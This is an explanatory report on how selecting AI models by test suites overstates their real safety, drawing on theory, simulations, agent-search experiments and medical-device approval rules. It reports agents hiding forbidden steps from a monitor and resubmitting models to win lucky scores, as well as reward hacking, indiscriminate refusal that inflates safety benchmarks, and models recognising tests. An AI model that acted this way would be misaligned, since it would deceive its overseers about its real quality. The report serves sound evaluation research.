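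Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same effect with a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. If the teacher drills general test-taking skill, the students come to differ less in that skill. The remaining correlation depends on other factors and is probably weaker. The students may still be better off than before, and so may the models. A low correlation among good candidates means that the suite can no longer rank them, but it doesn't by itself show that they are bad.

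Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a version of this for selection by a cutoff. When the property and the suite's total error are both normally distributed, and the property varies more than the error, the correlation between score and property among candidates above the cutoff shrinks towards zero as the cutoff rises. Those candidates' average honesty still rises, which is why they call this case "benign". With the original variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25, the correlation is 0.82 among all candidates, about 0.50 among the top 10% and about 0.40 among the top 1%. The top 1% still average 2.2 standard deviations more honest than the typical candidate.

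Selection can make models less honest if the suite-specific effect both varies more than honesty and is negatively correlated with it. For example, training changes that make a model evasive might reduce the outright lies that a suite counts while making the model less frank with users. Under the variances of 1, 3 and 1, a covariance of −1 between honesty and the suite-specific effect (a correlation of about −0.58) cancels the gain in honesty. With a more negative covariance, the highest-scoring candidate would on average be less honest than a random one.

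### When further selection does harm

When the parts of a score are independent and normally distributed, more selection always helps a little. It can hurt if the suite-specific effect is occasionally very large, as when a few candidates happen to find a way to exploit the scorer. Suppose the variances are again 1, 3 and 1, and each candidate has a 1% chance of an exploit that adds 15 units to its score, regardless of its honesty. A search over 15 candidates will usually contain no exploit, and on average it raises honesty by about 0.7 units. A search over 150 candidates has a 78% chance of containing at least one, and a candidate with the exploit almost always wins. The average lead in score rises from about 5 to about 14 units, while the average gain in honesty falls to 0.4.

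Theorists state the general condition in terms of tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously (2025)* summarises results showing that optimisation remains useful when the property has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the property's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* likewise finds only a very weak effect for normal errors, but shows that a measure can become negatively correlated with its goal if the errors follow a power law, under which huge values are rare but not negligible.

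Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors tend to go with low values of the property. In this case, the property falls towards its minimum as the cutoff rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In one instance of their formula, doubling the cutoff cuts the expected property to about a quarter. To tell how much damage selection would do, a tester would therefore need to know what kind of model produces extreme scores as well as how often they occur.

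Gao and colleagues observed such a reversal in an experiment. They worked with *reward models*, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A large reward model stood in for the truth. They trained smaller ones to imitate it and then optimised a chatbot's answers against the small models, in one set of runs by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers. The true score first rose and then fell. For picking the best of $n$ answers, it followed the curve

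$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues argue that the regressional effect, in its simple form, could never produce a fall. They mainly blame the extremal one, because heavy optimisation leads to answers unlike any on which the small models had learned to judge. Larger reward models, and those with more training data, held up better.

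A behaviour suite differs from a small reward model in many ways, and a gate chooses among training changes instead of single answers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how many candidates a gate can compare before the suite's score stops tracking the property. But it does show that a true score can start to fall while the measured score is still rising, and that the fall can't be detected from the measured score alone. The distance $d$ grows very slowly under this kind of selection, from 2.0 for 150 answers to 3.2 for 60,000.

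### Rejecting models and training against the test

Some alignment researchers think that selecting models by a test is fundamentally different from training against it. Their argument concerns tests for *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that depart from what the developers intended. Suppose that 10% of a company's training ideas lead to good models, and that the test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. The company tries ideas at random, discards every model that fails, and stops at the first pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 would produce good models, of which 90 pass, and 900 would produce bad models, of which 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, however many the company rejected first. On average, the company needs between five and six attempts to get a pass.

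The company could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If a small adjustment to the weights of any bad model that fails can produce one that is just as bad but passes, training will probably make that adjustment, because it proceeds by small adjustments that reduce the penalty. Nearly every model then passes, and the probability of a good one stays at about 10%. Rejecting models that fail can't cause this because it never alters a model.

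The arithmetic is right, but the 50% holds only if the company draws independently from a pool of known quality, stops searching at a set threshold, and learns nothing from failures. Ordinary hill-climbing meets none of these conditions.

The ideas aren't independent if they come from the same people, assumptions and data. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that 19% or 1% of its ideas are good, which still averages 10%. If the first model passes, it again has a 50% chance of being good. But each failure makes the 1% case more likely. If the company rejects ten models before one passes, that one has about a 25% chance of being good, and after twenty rejections the chance is about 12%. The number of rejected models therefore matters a good deal to anyone reading the result, and a passing score alone does not reveal it.

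Stopping at a threshold helps when exploits exist. In the earlier example with the 15-unit exploit, choosing the highest of 150 scores picks an exploit 78% of the time. If the developer instead accepts the first candidate that scores more than 3 units above the mean, about 9% of ordinary candidates pass, and only about one accepted model in ten has the exploit. The average gain in honesty is then about 0.7 units instead of 0.4, and the developer needs about ten attempts instead of 150. Biau shows that a threshold still inflates the reported score, because with enough equally good candidates one will pass any threshold by luck, but the accepted score then tends to be just above the threshold.

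Learning from failures does the most damage to the argument. A team that reads the failed transcripts, or merely notices which kinds of change tend to fail, will steer its next attempts towards passing. If as a result half of the bad models pass instead of a tenth, the probability that a passing model is good becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

The team might also learn to make better models, which would raise the share of good ideas above 10%. That share would have to reach about 36% to bring the probability back to 50%. We would need data on real teams to know whether they learn more about the property or more about the test, and the answer may well differ between suites.

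Critics of the argument reply that no sharp line separates training signals from validation signals in the first place. Many things in an ordinary training objective already correlate with good behaviour, and training data may contain examples of the very tests that a developer means to hold back. Bayes' rule applies to both approaches in the same form:

$$\text{odds that a passing model is good} = \text{odds before the test} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}$$

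Training on a test usually makes the test worse at separating good models from bad ones, but it may raise the odds that a model is good before it is tested. If training raised the share of good models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, the company would still do better than the 50% it gets by rejecting models that fail. Rejection is also expensive when every attempt is a full training run, and a company that can afford only two or three runs may care most about the quality of its first attempt.

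This reply supports the developer's choice, but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem. In the example, the developer has a better model, and because every model passes the test, the auditor would need other evidence for the 60%. A developer can have good reasons to use a suite this way, as long as nobody later treats its score as independent confirmation.

Proponents of the argument concede that developers don't sample at random, that earlier scores guide later ideas, that teams usually push for the highest score, and that people can overfit a validation set. They maintain that such searches are still closer to random rejection than to gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment used in training, and that overfitting through validation is much milder in practice. They also grant that a weak test achieves little if good models are rare. If 1% of ideas are good and good models pass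 only twice as often as bad ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being good. Several tests would help if they fail independently. Two tests of the original quality would raise the earlier 50% to 90%.

The reward-model experiment by Gao and colleagues offers some evidence on whether selection and training differ in kind or in degree. It compared picking the best of many answers with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to earn higher scores. The two methods looked very different when measured by distance from the original model. But at the same measured score, their true scores were fairly similar, and reinforcement learning even reached a higher peak. This suggests the damage depends largely on how far a method pushes the measured score. If so, selection is safer mainly because it pushes the score less, and an automated search with thousands of guided attempts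 would lose part of that advantage.

### A simulation of repeated alignment testing

Companies pass on data, settings and weights from one model to the next, so selection acts on a lineage. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models this as biological evolution. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value to the world and an effect on the test score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its true value is negative but it raises the score. In every generation the models take a fixed test, and those with higher scores are more likely to have descendants. Eicher ran each setting 50 times and added complications over five levels, including mutation and changing tests.

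At the simplest level, the outcome depends mostly on the correlation between the two numbers. With a correlation of zero, a quarter of beliefs start out deceptive and about 35% are deceptive at the end. With a perfect correlation, none are. At 0.8, Eicher's formula gives a starting share of about 10%, and the deceptive beliefs that became permanent still varied from run to run. Chance plays a large part here because descendants are exact copies, so the population soon settles on whatever its luckiest early members carried. A company could therefore run a good test and still end up with a bad lineage.

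At this level, stronger selection pressure mainly speeds up the process and barely changes where it ends. Pressure begins to affect the final score when mutation swaps random beliefs into the descendants. Under strong pressure, the final score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. The true value fell slightly, from −0.058 under weak pressure to −0.083 under strong pressure. A large rise in score alongside a small decline in true value is the expected result of hill-climbing on a partly irrelevant measure.

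Eicher reports a more alarming figure at the level where beliefs are drawn from three clusters, one benign, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the beliefs in the final population counted as deceptive. That 32% includes every belief with negative value and a positive effect on the score, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster, which is centred close to zero, meet that definition from the start. The real increase must therefore be smaller than the rise from 10% to 32% suggests.

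Eicher also tried changing the test. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell by 0.06. Steadily improving the correlation between test and value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered scores. Only combining both changes with mutation raised true value (by 0.12) and cut the deceptive share (by 8.7 points) without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether the new questions contributed to this result.

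The simulation contains no language model. Its beliefs are separate units whose effects add up, each with a value fixed at the start (the most complex level relaxes this a little). All evaluators are alike. Most importantly, Eicher chose the correlation between score and value, which largely determines the outcome. For a real suite, someone has to measure that correlation by testing the selected models on something other than the suite used to select them.

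## Controlled experiments on selecting training methods by benchmark

Chen and colleagues made this kind of measurement on real language models by evaluating the winning methods from their automated searches on other tests of the same behaviour. The study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, covers ten kinds of misbehaviour and 1,601 proposed methods. Some searches optimised for one benchmark instead of several, so the study also shows how much the choice of suite matters.

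### How the searches worked

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They tried to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The agents knew which benchmarks counted and what the untrained model scored on them, but never saw the test items. A monitor read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

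Each search tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, or on separate parts of one benchmark. The jailbreak items were harmful requests that used three tricks to get past a model's refusals: an added string of text, a role-play persona and a rewording.

Chen and colleagues then checked the results in three ways. A gate rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability. A held-out benchmark, which the agents were not permitted to read, tested the same failure in a new setting. They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the target over several turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge.

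The held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks that the search optimised for. For example, a search that targeted lying under pressure could not use a test of lying on instruction as its held-out benchmark, because the two are different mechanisms. This is a sensible way to check whether a fix generalises, but a good result in this example supports a claim only about lying under pressure, not about honesty in general.

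### Where the gains carried over

The table shows the share of the headroom each winning method closed on the benchmarks it climbed. Prompt injection means obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output, and reward hacking means exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

| Failure | Methods proposed | Headroom closed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
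| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Deception | 162 | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79% | Instructions hidden in tool output |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67% | An unseen type of attack |
| Social bias | 169 | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A regulation left out of a climbed benchmark |
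| Power seeking | 125 | 41% | Unseen games from a climbed benchmark |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Errors in summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 216 | 26% | False premises over several turns |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues used whichever leading method had the best held-out score for each failure. The gains persisted when they ran its training program on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The chosen method was also safer than the untrained model under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is a more independent check than the held-out benchmark, because they did not use it to choose anything in these ten searches.

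So selecting on several benchmarks at once did produce real changes in behaviour, but their size is less certain. The deception winner closed 82% of the headroom on its suite, and the prompt-injection winner closed 79%. In three-turn Petri audits, the deception winner lowered the average rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, while the prompt-injection winner lowered it from 8.7 to 2.1. If 1 counts as a perfect rating, those changes close 28% and 86% of the gap. The scales differ, and an audit that grades the worst moment of a conversation is harsher than a single test question. Still, nobody could have predicted so large a difference in the audits from the two suite scores.

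Some of the held-out tests were also similar to the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for. The power-seeking test used particular games set aside from one of those benchmarks, and the privacy test used one regulation set aside in the same way. Both tests fall somewhere between fresh items from the same benchmark and a separate held-out suite.

The choice of target models may also have inflated the gains a little. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the usable model with the most room to improve. The lowest of several noisy starting scores tends to be below the model's true score.

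### Climbing a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether a search needs several benchmarks by running a prompt-injection team against only one, Open Prompt Injection. They then retrained the winning method from its source code and tested the resulting model on the whole group of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (climbed) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
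| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

A negative figure means the model did worse after training than before. This method would have scored zero under the main study's geometric mean. Retraining also rules out the possibility that the original winner was a lucky training run.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the team's discovery was specific to the surface of one benchmark. They cite the two Tensor Trust results in their discussion, but their chart also shows a 69.4% gain on InjecAgent, almost as large as the gain on the climbed benchmark. That gain is hard to explain if the discovery was specific to one benchmark's surface. InjecAgent hides instructions in tool output, and Open Prompt Injection hides them in data the model is processing. Tensor Trust collects attacks from an online game in which players try to take over a defended model or extract a secret from it.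 The method may have taught the model to ignore commands inside material it was given to work on, without teaching it to resist a direct attack.

The choice of held-out test can therefore change an audit's conclusion. An auditor who relied only on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, would have approved the single-benchmark winner, even though that model had become worse at resisting extraction attacks. With only Tensor Trust, the auditor would have concluded that the training had achieved nothing.

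Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini. One team tried to raise the model's score on HarmBench, one on JailbreakBench and one on StrongREJECT, all of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The teams proposed 1,188 methods. They trained and scored 453 of these, and 405 passed the gates.

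Every team succeeded on its own benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimized for. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three winners had mean scores within 0.03 of the untrained model's.

For each winner, the score rose on one of the three unseen benchmarks and fell on the other two, so a mean change near zero does not imply that the models' behaviour on those benchmarks stayed the same. A developer who reported only the score that rose could present the method as a success on an independent test.

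These results come from one small model and three winning methods. Winning methods have undergone the most selection, so lower-ranked methods might transfer better. The main study's jailbreak search used the same model but selected methods by their scores on HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench together. Its top method did improve the held-out score, on StrongREJECT. The two experiments also differed in team size, but the number of benchmarks most likely explains the different outcomes, as the earlier model of suites with unrelated quirks would predict.

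A training method can improve scores on one benchmark in a suite much more than on another. In one search for methods to reduce sycophancy, Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The best method closed 37.0% of the headroom on a benchmark about giving honest feedback but only 1.1% on one built from people's accounts of personal disputes. Without that restriction, the best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on the first benchmark and 33.3% on the second. If the suite had contained only the feedback benchmark, both methods would have looked like clear progress against sycophancy.

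Chen and colleagues recommend climbing as many benchmarks as possible. This is good advice for a developer who wants a better model, but it leaves everyone else with fewer independent tests, because a benchmark can't serve as one after it has been climbed. StrongREJECT, for example, was a fair check on the main jailbreak search, but not for the team that climbed it.

### How refusing everything earns a high score

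A benchmark of only harmful requests gives full marks to a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones. The jailbreak teams therefore had to pass a second gate, which measured how often the model complied with harmless requests. This gate changed the leaderboards considerably. On HarmBench, the methods it rejected closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the gate required 58%.

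The same thing happened on larger models. Chen and colleagues ran week-long searches on two open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and used Petri to score ten safety dimensions together. Their formula multiplied the geometric mean over the dimensions that improved by the share of dimensions that did. On GLM-4-32B, the best submission that passed every gate scored 21.6. Another submission scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten dimensions. On helping with harmful plans, it closed 43% of the headroom, compared with 9% for the submission that passed. The gate rejected the higher-scoring submission, and every submission that scored between the two, for refusing too many reasonable requests.

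Anyone who saw only the ten safety scores would have chosen the rejected model. Chen and colleagues knew to add a gate for over-refusal because it is a well-known problem, but a search can also exploit weaknesses that nobody has thought of. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues answer that fallible human judgement matters less in their study because an objective benchmark determines what works. But people choose the benchmarks and the gates, and a search can find the gaps in those too. In an earlier study of automated researchers, Anthropic found agents exploiting the measure in ways that the human researchers had not anticipated, and concluded that the main bottleneck was finding measures that agents could optimise without overfitting.

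### Auditing methods along the leaderboard

To test whether a higher suite score generally goes with better behaviour, which an audit of the winner alone can't show, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures, with 100 three-turn conversations each. They ranked only methods that passed the ability gate and scored above zero. Lower ratings indicate safer behaviour.

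| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Benchmark scores predicted audit results well in the bottom half of the leaderboard but poorly in the top half. The top-ranked method on deception did no better in the audit than the median method, and on prompt injection, moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top added only 0.4 points to an improvement of 6.2. The lowest-ranked method on deception had a slightly positive benchmark score but behaved significantly worse than the untrained model.

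This pattern fits the theory that selection first picks up real improvements and then, increasingly, quirks of the suite. Chen and colleagues leave the cause open, however, and offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish. The suite may have a ceiling, past which higher scores don't correspond to anything the audit measures. The small models may already be as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Or the returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat on a linear one.

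The margins of error are also wide. On deception, the median method scored 5.42 ± 0.64 and the winning method scored 5.65 ± 0.61. If those errors are independent, the winner could be about 0.7 points safer than the median method or 1.1 points less safe. Each leaderboard position is also represented by only one method, and another method with the same rank might have behaved differently. A simpler possible explanation for the prompt injection result is that an average of 2.1 on a scale that starts at 1 leaves little room for improvement.

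Two further searches suggest that rank alone is an unreliable guide. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy and power-seeking searches, requiring each proposal to be unusual. On power seeking, the best unusual method matched the ordinary winner's suite score of 41% but was far safer under Petri. On sycophancy, the unusual method scored higher, 34% against 23%, but did worse under Petri and was barely better than the untrained model. These results show that such reversals happen, but one search of each kind is too few to estimate how often.

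In the ten main searches, the best score reached, on average, about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. A company that stopped then would have lost only about a fifth of the final score and, if the audit results are typical, might have lost even less of the improvement in behaviour.

### What the gates let through

Chen and colleagues used another model to search the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and confirmed 39 cases. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format and eight involved hiding a forbidden step from the monitor, with some overlap. In the most common kind, with 26 cases, the agent simply resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only these resubmissions succeeded, and one reached the top three of its leaderboard.

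A rule against repeats does not remove the problem, because an agent that changes one minor setting and resubmits gets another chance at a lucky score. No monitor would call that cheating, and ordinary hill-climbing does it all the time without any bad intent. The remedy is to score promising candidates several times and average the results, and to record every attempt so that an outsider can correct for the number of attempts. Final scores also varied a great deal between whole searches. When Chen and colleagues repeated a search under the same conditions, the results differed by more than the gaps between different versions of their set-up, whose scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%.

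The ability gate had the opposite weakness, because it missed differences that were probably real. As noted earlier, it could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points, partly because there were few items and partly because the two confidence intervals could not overlap. With 200 items, each interval extends up to 7 points either side of the score, so the scores must differ by up to 14 points before the intervals separate. A standard test of the difference between two scores would require a gap of at most about 10 points, and a test that compared the two models' answers item by item would probably require a smaller one.

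Looking at all ten winners together would have revealed the damage without any new data, because instruction-following fell in every one. If training had no effect on instruction-following, this would happen about once in a thousand times, assuming independent runs (some started from the same model, so they were not fully independent). The reward-hacking winner also passed the gate, despite having the largest drop in school mathematics, 10 points. A model that went through a series of training changes, each checked by such a gate, could lose a good deal of ability without ever failing.

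Searches also tend to end at the edge of a gate. In the two week-long runs, a submission failed if the lower end of its confidence interval for over-refusal was above a fixed threshold. The winner on the 32-billion model had an interval that began exactly at the threshold, 1.024, and the winner on the 72-billion model passed by 0.001. Both best estimates were above the threshold, so the selected models probably refused somewhat more than the ones they started from. When refusing more raises the score, we should expect a search to move towards the threshold, and the candidates that pass to include some with lucky measurements.

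In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This early version had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. The search optimized for scores on Petri audits of ten failures instead of public benchmarks, because frontier models already work as agents. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

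The 65% can't be interpreted in the same way as the Petri results in the ten main searches. In those searches, the audit was an independent check on methods selected by other tests, whereas here the agent chose its solution because it did well on the audit. New scenarios would remove some of the luck from that score, but the auditor and judge would still have the same biases, and a method could have scored well because it suited them. The comparison with the released model is also unfair because only the agent's solution is known to have been selected on this audit. A fair comparison would need a different kind of audit with a different judge.

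### Small models and half-hour training runs

Short runs on small models made it possible to test hundreds of methods, but they limit what the study shows about a company's main model. Half an hour on one processor is enough to adjust a finished model, but not to test what happens when a developer selects among changes to months of training, where an early choice affects everything that follows. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers often do after such adjustments.

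The failure of the single-benchmark winners to generalise may also depend on model size. A larger model might learn a general rule from the same narrow training, in which case the results from small models exaggerate the problem. But a larger model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested and could learn to behave well only then. The week-long searches included a gate for this evaluation awareness, but its scale mainly rated signs that appeared in the conversation, such as a statement that the scenario was fictional, so it could miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

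Some failures can't appear in this kind of experiment. Chen and colleagues note that harder ones may emerge only when a model works as an agent for days, and measuring them would take many long runs. Anthropic adds that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. A search over 150 short runs can't optimise against such failures or show whether the method it selects has made them worse.

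### Heavier selection in best-of-n experiments

These searches also apply fairly light selection pressure compared with earlier work. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes many answers to the same question and a scorer picks the best. This takes much less compute than training a new model for every candidate, so researchers can select among thousands. In the classic example, the 2022 reward-model experiments, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the rise and fall of the true score using up to 1,000 answers per question, and the curve correctly predicted the result at 60,000.

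They also varied the size of the model that wrote the answers. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its ordinary answers. In that setting, at least, the larger model did not exploit the scorer sooner.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains when the fall occurs. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true score either moves in only one direction or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best place to stop. The paper's method for finding that place needs a sample of answers with both measured and true scores, so a developer who has only the measured score can't use it.

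Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of both groups are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, selection helps at first and later does harm. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

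$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This happens at about 260 answers if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, but at about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5. A small difference in spread can therefore decide whether a search of 150 candidates is safe. The formula is about answers, not training methods, but the jailbreak searches have a similar structure. Most methods that made the model refuse indiscriminately would have been easy to recognise as bad, yet they could reach scores that real improvements rarely did.

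One way to delay the fall in accuracy is to have the scorer penalize unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the usual rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but with this penalty, accuracy kept improving as the number of answers grew. Another way is to retrain the scorer, a reward model, on new human feedback. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that this slows the decline, but that each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

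How much selection a scorer can support depends on how much its makers know about the real goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among the answers, $K$ measures how far selection has moved the model's answers (it equals $d^2$ in Gao and colleagues' curve), $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to build the scorer, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

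The experiment testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judge, scorers trained on 600 to 300,000 of that model's comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. As predicted, the best achievable true score grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range of $M$, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ increases by only 40%, so each further gain in true quality requires far more information about what people want.

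## Simulated approvals and medical-device rules for repeated changes

Makers of medical software faced the problem of repeated testing early. If a company retrains a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans after approval, the new version may be better or worse. Testing it requires scans with known answers, which are scarce because specialists have to read them or the company has to wait for a diagnosis. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe a blood test for cancer whose maker may wait up to 30 months to learn whether a result was right. They add that companies have sometimes changed medical products mainly to extend patents or hinder competitors, so a regulator can't assume that every update is meant to improve the product.

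The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved medical-device software in a "locked" form and reviewed later updates separately, which is slow for a product that could change every month. In 2019 the agency proposed letting makers release updates under a plan agreed in advance, and statisticians, some of them at the FDA, began to simulate how such plans could go wrong. Because the true quality of every model in a simulation is known, they could count exactly how often a gate approved a bad change. However, the models are small, and the statisticians decide how the developer behaves.

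### Fifty harmful changes and one test set

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tests 50 changes to a prediction model on the same 100 cases. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model). The starting model was the formula that had generated the data, so every change made it worse.

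The developer searched by hill-climbing and learned only whether each change had passed. Only six of the 100 variables mattered, and the developer tried giving weight to the others one at a time, in both directions. After an approval, the developer pushed the same variable further until a version failed. To pass, a change had to beat the original model's AUC by a required margin in a statistical test at the 10% level, and that margin rose by 0.01 after each approval.

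This gate approved at least one inferior model in 75% of 400 repetitions. By the end, the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the gate, but its true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. Limiting feedback to pass or fail is therefore not enough to protect a test set. The tester also has to account for the number of tests, by using either more items, as in the earlier bounds on adaptive reuse, or a stricter standard for each test.

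The 75% comes from a simulated developer who was trying to exploit the test and had no real improvements to find, so it does not estimate what happens in practice. The rate could have been higher, since fifty independent tests of changes that made no difference would produce at least one false approval 99.5% of the time. The simulated rate was lower because the changes were harmful and therefore less likely to pass, and probably also because similar changes tend to pass or fail together.

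### Passing on the error budget

Feng and colleagues then compared ways of keeping the chance of approving any bad change below 10% over the whole series. This 10% works as an error budget that all the tests share. The simplest method, a Bonferroni correction, divides it equally among all the tests that could ever take place. With pass-or-fail feedback the possible changes form a branching tree, as described earlier, and 15 rounds give $2^{15}-1 = 32{,}767$ possible tests. Each one gets

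$$\frac{0.10}{32{,}767} \approx 0.000003$$

To pass at that level, an improvement has to be about 4.5 standard errors above the requirement, compared with 1.3 for a single test at the 10% level, so many real improvements would fail.

The remedy keeps the 10% limit but spends the budget more cleverly:

1. The tester reports only whether a change passed.
2. Before the first test, the developer divides the budget among the possible tests and can give larger shares to the likelier ones.
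3. When a change passes, the tester passes its share on to later tests. When a change fails, its share is spent.
4. The tester relaxes the standard where changes resemble each other or follow a plan that the developer filed in advance.

In the simulations, 80% of any share that became free went to the next test, 80% of the remainder to the one after that, and so on. If the same rule divides the initial budget, the first test gets 8%. If that test fails, the second gets 1.6% and the third 0.32%. If it passes, its 8% becomes available again and the second test gets 6.4%. A developer can keep testing for a long time during a run of good changes, but repeated failures soon leave almost none of the budget.

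An approval uses up none of the allowed error probability. The first test's 8% covers the risk of approving a bad change. If the change was good, there was no such risk, so the 8% is still available for later tests. If it was bad, the error has already happened, and further errors can't raise the probability of making at least one.

The prespecified plan in the fourth step defines exactly how to produce hypothetical updates, such as by retraining every month on all the data so far with fixed settings. The tester scores these updates on the test set but never reveals the results or releases the models. If the developer's real changes resemble the planned ones, chance will affect both sets of scores in much the same way, and the tester can correct for a search much smaller than the full tree. If the developer followed the plan exactly, the correction would grow with the number of rounds (15)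 instead of the number of possible tests (32,767). The 10% guarantee still holds if the developer departs from the plan, but the tests become harder to pass.

Feng and colleagues simulated a more ordinary developer, who retrained a model on a growing set of data and mostly proposed real improvements, to see how many good changes each method approves. The simulation used 800 test cases and allowed up to 15 tests. On average, the Bonferroni correction approved two changes. Passing on the budget raised this to 4.5, allowing for the similarity between successive changes raised it to 5, and the prespecified plan raised it to 5.5. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with Bonferroni. Most of the extra approvals came from passing on the budget, which is also the easiest part to adopt.

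The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

These test sets are far smaller than the 60,000 items in the earlier calculation for 150 pass-or-fail tests. They suffice because the procedure only limits the chance of approving a bad change. It doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every candidate, and it may reject good changes when the test set is too small to show their benefit.

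### Small losses that add up

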